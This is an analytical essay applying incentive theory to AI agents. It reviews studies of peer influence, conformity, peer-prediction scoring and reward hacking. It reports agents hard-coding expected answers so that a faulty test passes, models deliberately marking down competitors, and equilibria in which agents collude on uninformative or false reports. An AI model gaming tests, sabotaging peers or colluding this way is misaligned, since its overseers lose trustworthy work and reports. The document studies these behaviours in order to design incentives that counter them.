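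### Peers who cheat and peers who don't

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested peer influence with 1,260 agents in 420 teams. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. Each of the three agents had its own coding task with five tests. One test contradicted the written specification, so code that followed the specification could not pass all five. To add pressure, the researchers told each agent that its three previous attempts had failed.

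Once all three agents had run their tests, the scripted peer either posted one of two messages or stayed silent. A deviant peer said that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did this. An honest peer said that it had left the faulty test failing and had explained this in its report. Agents cheated in 62.9% of cases with a silent peer, 66.2% with a deviant peer and 55.7% with an honest one.

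The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, assigned the peers at random and used software to detect cheating, so the peer's message almost certainly caused these differences. But the effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Cheated, silent peer | Cheated, deviant peer | Cheated, honest peer | Read the peer's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.8% |
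| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 98.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

DeepSeek accounts for most of both average effects. Without DeepSeek, the deviant peer raises cheating by 0.6 percentage points instead of 3.3, and the honest peer lowers it by about 3 points instead of 7. Kimi cheated slightly less with a deviant peer than with a silent one.

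Sol never read the message. In 86% of cases, its code already contained the answer that the faulty test expected before the peer sent it, and Sol submitted as soon as the tests passed. Ozer and colleagues conclude that peers matter only to agents that have not yet decided what to do. This explains Sol's results but not Gemini's. Only 3.3% of Gemini's agents had cheated by their first test run, and nearly all of them read the message, yet an honest peer made almost no difference.

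Sol followed its own payoff more closely than any other model in Malenfant's game, and here it cheated every time. Under the instructions, the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, so cheating was the best response to that criterion. A model that follows incentives closely may well do so even when they are badly designed.

The experiment does not test peer pressure in the economic sense, because no reward depended on the peer and agents could finish without revealing anything to their teammates. Agents may simply have learned from the peer's message what their team tolerated. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice after hearing from a deviant peer, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent, and some called it a team norm.

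This suggests that a principal could reduce cheating by showing undecided agents an honest peer's report, though the benefit may not carry over to teams that combine models from different companies. In 60 such teams, agents cheated in 65.0% of cases with an honest peer and 60.0% with a silent one. That comparison is too small to show whether an honest peer reduces cheating in these teams.

Half the teams also read that a human auditor reviewed their chat. This should have improved their behaviour if agents reacted to observation as the students in Corgnet and colleagues' experiment did. Cheating was 3 to 8 percentage points lower in these teams, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. But more agents broke the rule against discussing their tasks (6.3% compared with 3.2%), often to report the faulty test. They may have treated the auditor as someone to report to.

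### An invented consensus

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether a model gives up a correct answer when it reads that other models disagree. The model had to find an identifier by linking three facts among irrelevant log entries. Every prompt also suggested a wrong identifier. For some prompts, Shehata and Li invented auditors. The model read either that one auditor would review its answer or that two, three or five named auditors had already agreed on the wrong identifier.

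The researchers ran 22,500 trials with three models, using text from three benchmarks as background. The table gives the share of correct answers when the background text came from software issues.

| Model | No auditors | One auditor, no stated view | Two auditors who agree | Five auditors who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
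| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

With the other two backgrounds, two auditors reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy to 0.43 and 0.09, and Gemini's to 0.59 in both cases. Claude's accuracy never changed by more than 0.02. Accuracy could fall even without a stated consensus. With one background, merely mentioning an auditor cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.25.

Shehata and Li call this "cognitive loafing", by analogy with people who work less in groups, but they did not measure how much computation the models used. In the software trials with five auditors, only 37% of GPT-5.4's answers were correct, yet its written reasoning scored an average of 3.56 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts. In some trials, the model therefore seems to have done the work and then conformed to the auditors' answer, without saving any effort.

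The task was also artificial, because the models did not fix the software issues and the auditors' opinion had no consequences for them. No control repeated the wrong identifier without attributing it to auditors, so repetition might explain part of the effect.

Even if the models were responding to the auditors, the cause may not have been anything like peer pressure. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where people follow others who may know better, from normative conformity, where they follow others to fit in or avoid disapproval. Only normative conformity resembles the shame in Kandel and Lazear's model. Even without such pressure, an agent unsure of its answer has good reason to give some weight to several capable auditors who agree.

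Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, designed tasks to separate informational from normative conformity and, as their title indicates, found the normative kind in language models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but more strongly in the informational setting than in the normative one. Both kinds probably occur, and the balance likely depends on the model and the task.

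Adding more peers does not reliably increase their influence. In Shehata and Li's trials, accuracy was usually lowest with two auditors and partly recovered with five, although the mix of auditors also changed. In the Asch study, named after the psychologist who tested conformity to a unanimous group, ten peers were often less influential than five. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80–88% of the time, whether it came from a few casual remarks or an executive order. In Claveria-Mayol and colleagues' network model, every hard-working colleague adds to an agent's effort. If AI agents respond to others' effort as they respond to others' opinions, that model would describe them poorly.

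### Steady costs, best responses and falling behind

The standard model assumes that each agent's cost of effort follows a stable formula, c·e²/2. Sreenivas and Larson's curves support a stable, measurable cost for a given model on a given kind of task, but they contradict this formula. The small Llama model can reach at most 50% accuracy on the maths questions, so another percentage point costs five times as much at 40% accuracy as it does just above zero. An agent that can switch models can also change its costs abruptly. All the experiments on stated incentives specified the cost in the prompt, so it is untested whether a model acts as if its own computation were costly when no cost is mentioned.

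The evidence supports best response for Sol and Nemotron in the scripted game and for the bandit algorithm under linear contracts. It contradicts best response for Fable in the scripted game, and for Opus when it has a lot to lose. The language models that spent too few tokens also failed to best-respond, even though they were told to maximise profit. A principal should try at least two slopes on the particular model and task before relying on a formula for the best slope, because even a capable model that understands the payoffs may not follow them.

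None of these experiments tested aversion to falling behind. A test would need to show an agent how hard its peers worked and measure whether it then worked harder. The closest evidence is about answers rather than effort, and it does not match the theory well. If agents lose (λ/2)(e_1 − e_2)² from a difference in effort, the pull towards a peer grows with that difference. In the Asch study, models readily moved to an answer close to their own and hardly ever to a distant one. The two Claude models in Ozer and colleagues' experiment did not move at all.

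The peer-pressure argument for giving a weaker agent steeper incentives therefore has no experimental support yet for AI agents. The arguments based on limited liability and on work that is only as good as its worst part still require agents to respond to their own rewards, which a principal can check directly, but they don't require agents to dislike falling behind.

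## Can comparison replace a known right answer?

Comparison can partly replace a known right answer. A principal that does not know the answer can still set rewards so that each agent does best by honestly reporting what it found, as long as the other agents do the same. But comparing answers cannot expose a mistake that all the agents share, and language models share many of their mistakes.

In the models so far, the principal could measure each agent's output, even if luck made the measurement noisy. Now suppose two agents review a patch and one reports a bug. If nobody has time to check the report, the principal can compare it only with the other agent's report.

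### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme is an agreement reward, which pays an agent when its report matches its peer's. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a theoretical paper about AI agents, shows the problem with this scheme using an example with two equally likely states. In one state, both agents have type H. In the other, one agent has type L and its peer has type H, and each agent is equally likely to be the one with type L.

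In the patch review, H could mean that an agent found nothing, and L could mean that it found a bug. If the patch is sound, neither agent finds anything, and if it has a bug, exactly one of them finds it. The principal wants both agents to approve a sound patch and reject a faulty one.

An agent that finds the bug is certain that its peer missed it. An agent that finds nothing assigns probability 2/3 to its peer also having found nothing and 1/3 to its peer having found a bug.

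Suppose the principal pays an agent 1 when its report matches that of an honest peer, and nothing otherwise. An agent that found the bug gets nothing for reporting it and 1 for hiding it, so it lies. An agent that found nothing expects 2/3 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a bug, so it tells the truth. Both agents therefore always report that they found no bug, and the principal learns nothing from their reports.

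The agreement reward also discourages agents from doing the review. An agent that skips the review and reports H matches an honest peer 3/4 of the time, while one that does the review and reports honestly matches that peer only half the time.

Agreement rewards work better when a bug is easy to find. Suppose half of all patches have a bug and each agent independently finds it with probability 0.8. An agent that finds the bug expects its peer to have found it too, so it earns more by reporting honestly, although both agents would earn even more by always reporting H. The reward fails on subtle bugs that one reviewer catches and the other misses, the cases where a second reviewer is most useful.

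### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Peer prediction treats an agent's report as a forecast of its peer's report. The principal works out what an agent with that finding would believe about its peer, and scores this belief against what the peer actually reports. Bergemann and colleagues use a quadratic score:

score = 2·β_r(p) − Σ_x β_r(x)²

Here r is the agent's report, p is the peer's report, and β_r(x) is the probability that an agent of type r assigns to its peer having type x.

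For a report of H, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and their squares sum to 5/9. The agent scores 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if the peer also reports H, and 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 if the peer reports L. For a report of L, the probabilities are 1 and 0, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1 or 0 − 1 = −1.

| Agent's report | Score if the peer reports H | Score if the peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

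Suppose again that the peer is honest. An agent of type H expects (2/3)·(7/9) + (1/3)·(1/9) = 5/9 from reporting H, and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from reporting L. An agent of type L knows that its peer will report H, so it gets 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H. Both types gain 2/9 by telling the truth.

The gain has a simple explanation. If an agent's true belief is β, its expected score from reporting r is

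Σ_x β(x)² − Σ_x (β(x) − β_r(x))²

The agent cannot change the first sum. The second is the squared distance between the agent's beliefs and the beliefs its report implies, which is zero when the report is honest. In the example, a lie moves each of the two probabilities by 1/3, so the agent loses 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9.

An honest report is useful only if the agents then act on it. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, each agent gets 1 from approving a patch, however bad the patch is. The full reward for agent i is therefore

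Λ·score − a_i

if both agents take the action that the principal wants given their reports, and minus infinity otherwise. The action a_i is 1 if the agent approves and 0 if it rejects, so subtracting it cancels the agent's taste for approving. Λ sets how much the score counts. The infinite penalty keeps the proof short, but a fine slightly above 1 would also work here, because an agent never gains more than 1 by approving against instructions.

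Bergemann and colleagues' score can reward hidden effort, although they do not model it. An agent that skips the review believes its peer will report H with probability 3/4, so its best report is H, which earns an average score of 11/18. Reviewing and reporting honestly earns an average of 2/3, which is 1/18 more. If doing the review lowers the agent's payoff by 1, the principal therefore needs a Λ of at least 18.

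That is expensive if the reward is money. Under limited liability, the principal would have to add 18 to every payment so that the lowest one is zero, and then pay each agent 30 on average for a review that costs 1 to produce. Other payment rules might be cheaper. In training, a large score costs the developer nothing, so peer prediction is much better suited to setting training scores than to paying providers.

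### What the theorem requires

Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method generalizes to any rule the agents are able to follow. For each such rule, a large enough Λ makes honesty and obedience an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by lying or disobeying if the others do neither. The proof assumes finitely many types, and its other conditions are demanding.

Any two types an agent might have must lead to different beliefs about its peers. Two agents reviewing unrelated patches don't meet this condition, because what one finds doesn't help it predict what the other will report.

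The principal also has to know these beliefs. Suppose it computes the scores as above, assuming that half of all patches have a bug, when only one in ten does. An agent that finds nothing is 95% sure that its peer found nothing either. It expects a score of 0.74 for reporting honestly and 0.89 for inventing a bug, because its true belief is closer to the belief that the principal assigns to L. In this example, inventing a bug has the higher expected score whenever fewer than two patches in seven have a bug.

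Finally, rewards must have no upper limit. An agent that poses as another type may gain because the principal then cancels the wrong preference. If it can gain at most M, and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs, then Λ = M/δ is large enough. If two types differ by 0.1 in each of two probabilities, δ is 0.02 and Λ is 50 times M. Bergemann and colleagues argue that rewards for AI agents can be free and unbounded. This is plausible in principle for training scores, but methods such as GRPO divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels any increase in their overall scale.

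### An equilibrium that conveys nothing

Honesty is an equilibrium under the quadratic score, but there are others. Suppose agent 1 always reports L and agent 2 always reports H, whatever they find. Agent 1 scores 1 and would get only 7/9 by switching to H. Agent 2 scores 1/9 and would get −1 by switching to L. Neither can score higher by switching, and neither needs to review anything. The principal rejects every patch.

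The two scores add up to 10/9, compared with 4/3 when both agents are honest. Two agents that shared their rewards would therefore prefer honesty. But agent 1's own score is higher here than the average of 2/3 it would get by being honest.

This still improves on the agreement reward, because both agents always reporting H is no longer an equilibrium. If the peer always reports H, an agent raises its score from 7/9 to 1 by switching to L. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out every bad equilibrium to future work. The risk of a bad equilibrium is greater if agents can agree on false reports in advance.

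### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a version of peer prediction on language models. Their principal doesn't need to know the agents' beliefs, because another language model estimates the link between answers. Several models, called participants, answer a question. A model called the expert then estimates the probability of participant t's answer A_t twice, once with participant s's answer A_s in view and once without it. Participant s receives

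score = log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

added up over the other participants and over all the experts. An answer therefore scores well if reading it makes the other answers easier to predict. To learn how two participants' answers are related, the expert also reads their answers to three earlier questions.

The patch example shows that this score can reward honesty too. An expert that knows the probabilities starts with a 3/4 chance that the peer found nothing. If the agent reports a bug, the expert raises that chance to 1 and the agent scores log(4/3), or 0.29. If the agent hides the bug, the expert lowers the chance to 2/3 and the agent scores −0.12. In the paper's own example, a participant answers a question about the law of evidence with an invented rule about mind readers. Reading this answer lowers the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the invented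 answer scores −16.4.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. A participant's average score is the mutual information between its answers and its peers', which is zero if it always gives the same answer, so the agent that always reports L would lose its advantage. However, if all the participants swapped "bug" and "no bug", mutual information would stay the same, and they would score as well as honest agents once the expert had learned to interpret the swapped answers. A second theorem doesn't assume that everyone starts from the same beliefs, but it needs a large and varied pool of participants and experts.

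*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies a related idea without training. One model generates answers, and several others, built on different base models, judge them. The judges' score uses the determinant of a table of how often each pair of reports occurs together. In the patch example, the determinant has an absolute value of 1/16 when both agents are honest, and is zero when either agent always gives the same report.

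In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. The researchers used correct answers only to measure accuracy, which was 50.8% before any deceptive training.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of peer-prediction training | Share of the drop recovered |
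|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues call this most of the drop, though "a little over half" would be more accurate. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because accuracy rose by at most 0.1 percentage points between 3,200 and 6,400 steps. Still, peer prediction beat the obvious alternative of having a model grade each answer from 1 to 10, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

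The method also did well at telling honest models from models instructed to deceive. A judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction worked with size gaps of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out the answer unaided, so an honest participant adds little. A weak expert depends more on what it reads, so honesty helps it more and deception hurts it more.

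However, a strong expert can make the scores useless. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.10 with the 135-million-parameter expert and 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter one, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no measure such as correctness tend to be low, but this does not explain a negative correlation. When they averaged scores and accuracy within subjects, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

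Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing several on a small set of tasks with known answers. A principal still needs some right answers, but far fewer than it would need to grade every task. It also needs more computation than it would with a model judge. One evaluation of two 8-billion-parameter models on 37,000 questions took 20–80 hours on a graphics processor, while a model judge took 10–30 hours for one such model.

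The theorems cover a participant that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant lied, but better when two or three did. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant scored higher on average by being honest, whatever the others did.

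In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues recommend large and diverse groups to make collusion harder, but call this a heuristic and not a robust solution. They also describe a problem that doesn't involve collusion. If an agent knows something unrelated to what anyone else knows, reporting it doesn't help predict the others' answers, so the score doesn't reward it. An agent that finds an unusual bug could therefore get no reward for reporting it.

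### Training on the majority's answer

For questions with short answers, a developer can use the model's most common answer as a simpler signal. In this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers an unlabelled question many times, and the training procedure treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it. The reward is based on agreement among samples from one model. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to work by Zuo and colleagues in 2025.

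*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of majority voting into two kinds. In the first, the most common answer in the sample is, by chance, not the one the model gives most often overall. In the second, the answer the model gives most often is itself wrong. Larger samples reduce only the first kind of error.

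Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, a majority of 9 attempts is right 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 attempts about 98% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, these figures fall to 27% and about 2%, so taking more samples makes the wrong answer look more certain.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training makes this worse. If the majority is wrong, only the wrong attempts earn rewards. The model then gives the wrong answer more often, which increases that answer's majority in the next round. For example, if five of eight attempts share a wrong answer and three are right, subtracting the group's mean reward gives each wrong attempt an advantage of 0.375 and each right one −0.625. The method is also least reliable where known answers are scarcest, because wrong majorities become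 much more common as questions get harder.

A puzzle in Qiu and colleagues' slides shows how this could happen. The puzzle is how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. Even the puzzle's setter got it wrong when it appeared in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in 1982. If a model usually says 3, majority-vote training will make it say 3 more often. Peer prediction tries to use the fact that someone who knows the answer is 4 can often guess that others will say 3, while those who say 3 cannot guess who will say 4.

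Wang and colleagues propose more cautious updates when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the strongest existing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But it addresses only bad luck in sampling. A wrong answer that wins by a large margin still looks reliable, and in general nothing in the model's own answers can reveal the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds outside evidence by giving more weight to answers that a tool has checked. That seems the better remedy where a suitable tool exists, such as a program that can check a calculation.

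### When different models make the same mistakes

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have several models answer in turn and train on their combined answer, which they say is often more reliable than the individual ones. They also measure how informative each model's response is about the combined answer. Using several models may help avoid the biases of any one model, but a mistake they share can carry over into the combined answer.

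*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often went to a different answer. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to majority voting, since a principal without an answer key would not know which model was best.

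Models from unrelated companies can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. As models improve, they may therefore agree more often without their agreement becoming better evidence that an answer is right.

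An agreement reward is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over those options, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option 87% of the time, an answer they agree on is right only 82% of the time, barely more than the 80% that either model achieves alone.

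*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that separates these cases. Among pairs of answers where at least one is wrong, it is the share where both models give the same wrong answer. In the example, the measure is 0.04 for the independent models and 0.87 for the others.

Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical range of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. If the models are equally accurate, averaging their three forecasts reduces the error variance by 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2. Some of the correlation must come from surprising events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human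 figures come from earlier research, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

Shared noise is therefore a reason to compare agents when the principal wants to measure effort, but a problem when the principal wants to know the truth, because an error that both agents make looks like confirmation. Peer prediction does not solve this problem, because it rewards an agent for honestly reporting what it found, and an honest agent can make the same mistake as its peers.

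### Coupled rewards

If two agents are biased in opposite directions, the principal can use their disagreement to correct both. Bergemann and colleagues show this for agents that know the right answer θ but prefer to give a different one. For example, two providers might estimate how many hours a ticket will take. One bills by the hour and prefers high estimates, while the other wants to win the job and prefers low ones. The principal doesn't know θ and wants both estimates to be right.

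Agent i chooses a number a_i and, apart from any reward, receives

−(a_i − θ − b_i)²

where b_i is its bias. Left alone, each agent chooses θ + b_i. The principal loses the sum of the squared errors, b_1² + b_2². It does not know either bias, but it knows a curve that links them, b_2 = f(b_1). The curve slopes downwards and passes through zero, so the biases always have opposite signs unless both are zero.

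A simple penalty for disagreement would bring the two estimates together, but not necessarily at θ. If the biases are 1 and −2, a very heavy penalty, equal for both agents, moves both estimates to about θ − 0.5. Bergemann and colleagues therefore adjust each agent's reward to the curve. Let D = a_2 − a_1 be the difference between the estimates, and let g(s) be the value of b_1 at which the two biases differ by s. Because the curve slopes downwards, there is only one such value. The rewards depend on D alone, and as D rises they change at the rates

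agent 1: 2·g(D/η) + D

agent 2: −2·(g(D/η) + D/η) + D

The principal chooses η, a small positive number. Each agent adjusts its estimate until it has nothing more to gain, which happens when

a_1 − θ = b_1 − g(D/η) − D/2

a_2 − θ = b_2 − g(D/η) − D/η + D/2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D/η = b_2 − b_1. The difference between the estimates therefore reveals the difference between the biases, and the curve then gives each bias, so that g(D/η) = b_1 and g(D/η) + D/η = b_2. Putting these back into the equations cancels both biases. Agent 1 ends up at θ − D/2 and agent 2 at θ + D/2, and the principal's loss is

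η²·(b_2 − b_1)²/2

The principal can make this loss arbitrarily small by choosing a smaller η. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique, so this scheme avoids the uninformative equilibria that arise under the quadratic score. The agents don't report their biases first, because the scheme relies on the rewards alone to influence their estimates.

The rewards are easiest to understand when the biases are equal and opposite (b_2 = −b_1). Both agents then receive the same penalty for disagreement, (1/(2η) − 1/2)·D². If η is 0.1 and the biases are 1 and −1, the penalty is 4.5·D², the estimates settle at θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1, and the principal's loss falls from 2 to 0.02. If agent 2 is always twice as biased as agent 1, the curve is b_2 = −2·b_1 and agent 2's penalty has to be roughly twice as large as agent 1's.

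The result depends almost entirely on the curve being right. The table shows what happens if the principal sets the rewards assuming equal and opposite biases, but the true biases are different.

| True biases | Loss without coupled rewards | Loss with η = 0.1 | Loss as η approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 and −2 | 5 | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
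| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A mistake about the curve leaves a loss that no choice of η can remove. In the second and third rows, coupling still helps a lot because the biases are mostly opposed. In the last row, coupling does nothing because the agents agree, so there is no difference for the rewards to act on, and any bias they share passes in full into both estimates. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on a curve, and they leave open how best to couple rewards in that case.

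The three language models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* mostly erred in the same direction, which gives some reason to worry about shared biases. But they erred because they didn't know the right answer, whereas an agent in this formal model knows it and prefers another. If the agents were also unsure of θ, a heavy penalty for disagreement would give each a reason to discount what it alone had noticed and choose what it expected its peer to choose.

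A developer might try to create opposed biases on purpose, for instance by training one copy of a model to estimate high and another to estimate low. The developer would then have to check that the two biases were equal and opposite, most directly by testing both copies on tickets where it already knows how long the work took.

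## How can a single agent game the comparison?

An agent can win a comparison without doing better work. It can hinder its peer, copy its peer, gamble, impress the judge or influence what the judge compares. These tactics don't require another agent's cooperation, unlike joint slacking or mutual approval.

### Harming a peer

Any reward that falls when a peer's output rises gives an agent a reason to harm that peer. Edward Lazear, who helped develop the theory of tournaments, argued in 1989 that firms should narrow the pay gap between winners and losers when workers can sabotage each other.

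Suppose each agent in the earlier tournament can lower its peer's output by x, at a cost to itself of d·x²/2. Only the difference between the outputs matters, so a unit of sabotage improves an agent's chances as much as a unit of effort does. Each agent therefore chooses

(W_1 − W_2)·g(0) = c·e = d·x

If c is 1 and d is 4, the prize gap of 3.54 that produced an effort of 1 now also produces sabotage of 0.25. After the agents' costs, the principal keeps 0.125 per agent. The best gap is (d − c)/(d + c) times the original one, or 2.13, which leaves the principal with 0.225 per agent. If sabotage is as easy as effort (d = c), the best gap is zero.

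Sabotage also removes most of the case for relative performance evaluation, even when it costs four times as much as effort. An agent paid b·(y_1 − k·y_2) gains b·k for each unit of harm to its peer and loses b·k for each unit of help. In the earlier example with a common shock, sabotage at this cost lowers the best k from 1/2 to 1/8 and the best b from 0.40 to 0.35.

AI agents have shown some of the behaviour this theory predicts. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) had language models compete in debates and review each other's proposals. In some reviews, models deliberately marked opponents down, but their collective votes mainly followed answer quality. A fair judge reduced competitive behaviour. *neuralFOMO* (2025) asked eight models to choose between ways of splitting points with a peer, and found envy in some cases but not others. A principal should at least avoid asking competitors to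 grade each other.

The best remedy is often to give each agent its own copy of the codebase and computing budget, so that it cannot reach its peer's work. This is much easier with software than with people in an office. If the agents have to share a workspace, the principal can draw each agent's opponent at random after the work is done. With ten possible opponents, harming any one of them is worth a tenth as much. The principal can also reward the agents jointly, and Fleckinger and colleagues list the risk of sabotage among the reasons to do so.

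### Copying a peer's answer

If agents are rewarded for agreeing, one that can see its peer's answer does best by copying it. In the earlier example, half of all patches have a bug, and each reviewer independently finds it with probability 0.8. Two honest reviewers agree 84% of the time, while a reviewer that copies always agrees and does no work. The principal believes it has two independent opinions but has only one, so the chance that a bug goes undetected rises from 4% to 20%.

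Peer prediction also requires that agents not see their peers' reports before submitting their own. Under the earlier quadratic score, an agent that had already read its peer's report would always score highest by reporting the opposite. It would average 7/9 without reviewing anything, compared with 2/3 for an honest reviewer.

Evidence about AI agents is indirect here. In Shehata and Li's experiment, some models adopted a wrong answer that they believed several auditors shared, even though they got no reward for agreeing. A reward for agreement would presumably strengthen this tendency.

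To prevent copying, the principal should hide each agent's report until both are in. It can also keep agents from learning who their peer is, which matters more if they have other ways to communicate. Checks against known answers do little to deter copying, because an agent that copies a careful peer is right as often as the peer.

### Taking risks to win

When only rank counts, an agent that expects to lose can improve its chances by taking a riskier approach. Suppose an agent's output is 2 units below its peer's on average, and each agent's output varies with a standard deviation of 1. The weaker agent wins 8% of the time. If it switches to an approach with the same average but a standard deviation of 3, perhaps a complete rewrite instead of a small fix, it wins 26% of the time. Even if the rewrite lowers its average output by another unit, it wins 17% of the time.

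Equal agents can also have an incentive to take risks if there are many of them and only first place gets a prize. With ten equal agents, each wins 10% of the time, but if one of them doubles the standard deviation of its luck, it wins about 24% of the time.

Gambling isn't always bad for the team. If the team uses only the better of two patches, and can tell which one that is, it benefits from variety. For two agents with the same average quality, raising one agent's standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the expected quality of the better patch from 0.56 above that average to 1.26 above it. Gambling does harm when the team uses every agent's output, or when a bad rewrite looks good until it fails in production.

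*MemeEconomy* (2026) offers some evidence on whether agents take more risks when they fall behind. In its tournament, ten agents chose content to post and knew each other's scores. Posting the most harmful content risked a penalty if moderators removed it. Agents in the lower half of the ranking chose it 37.8% of the time, and those in the upper half 37.2%, so falling behind did not noticeably increase risk-taking. But harmful content was mostly a bad gamble, since nine of the ten agents would have scored higher without it, so the result doesn't show what agents would do when a gamble improves their chances.

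A principal that can measure output can remove this incentive to gamble by rewarding the margin of victory as well as the win. If the reward is linear in the margin, a gamble that doesn't change an agent's average output doesn't change its average reward either. A handicap also helps, because an agent with an even chance of winning has less to gain from luck.

### Neglecting what nobody measures

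In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom extended their model of hidden effort to agents with several tasks. An agent with a strong incentive on a task that is easy to measure moves effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. The principal may then do better with a weaker incentive, or none.

Suppose a coding agent divides 100 units of computation between passing tests, which the team measures, and making the code easy to maintain, which it doesn't. Each quality equals the square root of the computation spent on it. The team values both equally, so the best division is 50 and 50, for a total value of 14.1. The agent gives equal weight to its reward and to the team's real aims, which it may care about because of earlier training.

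Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI agents and the reward models that score them in training. For each quality i, they define a distortion index, which is the agent's effective weight on the quality divided by the principal's weight w_i:

D_i = (λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i)/w_i if the score covers the quality

D_i = 1 − λ if it does not

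Here r_i is the reward's weight on the quality, and λ is how much the agent follows the score instead of the principal's aims. In the example, λ is 1/2 and both of the principal's weights are 1.

| Reward slope on tests | Index for tests | Index for maintainability | Computation on tests | Computation on maintainability | Value to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 13.9 |
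| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 94 | 6 | 12.1 |

A steeper slope might also lead the agent to use more computation in total. But raising the slope from 0.5 to 3 would benefit the team only if total computation rose by at least 31%, or by more if the team pays for the computation.

Wang and Huang prove that an agent never gives an unscored quality more effort than the principal would want, and usually gives it less. They assume that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of qualities, that its resources are fixed, that each quality has diminishing returns, and that λ is above zero, so the score itself influences the agent. The paper contains no experiments. The result has practical appeal because a developer can inspect a reward model and estimate its weights, which an employer can rarely do with a human supervisor's judgement.

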